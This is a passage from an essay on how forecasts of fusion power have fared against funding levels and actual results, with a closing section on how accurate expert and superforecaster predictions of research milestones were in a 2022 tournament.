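| Maximum effective effort | around 1990 | $20.1 billion |
| Accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
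| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Moderately expanding | early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Level of effort | perhaps never | not estimated |

This is close to the model in which progress is proportional to cumulative effort. Across all the plans except the fastest, the total cost hardly changes, and the date depends on how quickly the money arrives.

Funding for fusion arrived slowly. In 1980 Congress adopted the goal of demonstrating the engineering feasibility of magnetic fusion by the early 1990s, and acknowledged that this would require doubling funding within seven years (U.S. Code). Dean writes that the government never implemented the law. The Department of Energy (1985) saw less urgency because the energy crisis had eased. The plan for a reactor in 1998 called for $746 million in 1990, in 1978 dollars. The actual 1990 budget was $318 million, less than half that amount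 even before adjusting for inflation.

That year an advisory committee, FPAC (1990), set new targets of a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040. Its plan needed $620 million in 1996, two and a half times what Congress provided.

The missed dates are therefore weak evidence against the 1976 plan, because its forecasts were conditional on funding that never came. But well-funded projects can also run late. The National Ignition Facility in California, a multi-billion-dollar laser built mainly for military research, was meant to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. In Wurzel and Hsu's data, its best shots in both 2017 and 2019 released only about 3% as much energy as the laser delivered, so a forecaster looking at the results in 2019 would have seen a plateau. The figure then jumped to 69% in August 2021, passed 100% in December 2022 and reached 413% in April 2025.

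These percentages leave out most of the electricity needed to run the laser. *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that no fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumes. The triple product is also an imperfect measure. The tokamak shot with the highest triple product produced fusion power equal to 16% of its heating power. Two years later, a shot at another tokamak reached 63% with a lower triple product.

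The triple product also covers only part of the problem. ERDA's planners listed 21 things a demonstration reactor would need. Four were matters of physics, and the other 17 included durable materials, tritium handling, maintenance and acceptable costs. A 40,000-fold gain in the triple product is little evidence of progress on any of those 17. In June 2026 the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems published detailed designs for a power plant, but *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026) reports that some researchers still see big engineering challenges.

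Laplace's rule, which uses none of this information, describes the official dates surprisingly well. Turchi (2022) recalls in *Fusion power's future* that the promised wait for a reactor kept matching the age of the research, first at ten years, then twenty, then thirty. The two American plans roughly fit this pattern. Research began around 1950. In 1976, after about 26 years, the aggressive plan put the reactor 22 years away. In 1990, after about 40 years, the committee's target was 35 years away.

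Several of today's companies have broken the pattern by promising commercial plants by the early 2030s, although the rule gives only about an 11% chance of success in the next ten years. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, says that connecting a fusion plant to the grid within five to ten years "will never happen".

Fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If progress depends on cumulative effort, this should bring the date forward. A direct test may come soon from SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building. The company expects it to be the second machine to release more fusion energy than it takes to heat the fuel (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). Wurzel and Hsu list SPARC for 2027, after a delay. Success would show that the physics can advance again, but most of the engineering would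 remain to be done.

Another company, Helion, has changed its forecasts in ways that make them hard to score. It originally said its Polaris prototype could demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine uses, as soon as 2024. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the stated goal is now "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy becomes electricity. Helion said the term "net electricity" had caused confusion. The company also used to predict that its first power plant would produce electricity by 2028. It now predicts that the plant will "begin initial operations" that year, but hasn't defined the phrase. Someone who recorded only whether Helion met its latest goals could miss both changes.

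### How accurate are forecasts of research milestones?

Fusion forecasters have mostly been too optimistic, but adding a few decades to every research forecast would be a mistake. A 2022 tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be settled.

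The experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the median expert had forecast 0.6 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $3.50 and $4.50.

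Overall, subject experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but they did not beat extending the trend.

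This supports extending trends over two or three years, but it is weaker evidence for longer forecasts. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and a rule that assumes no change does well on such questions until something changes. The tournament also does little to show whose long-term forecasts to trust, because participants' accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks.
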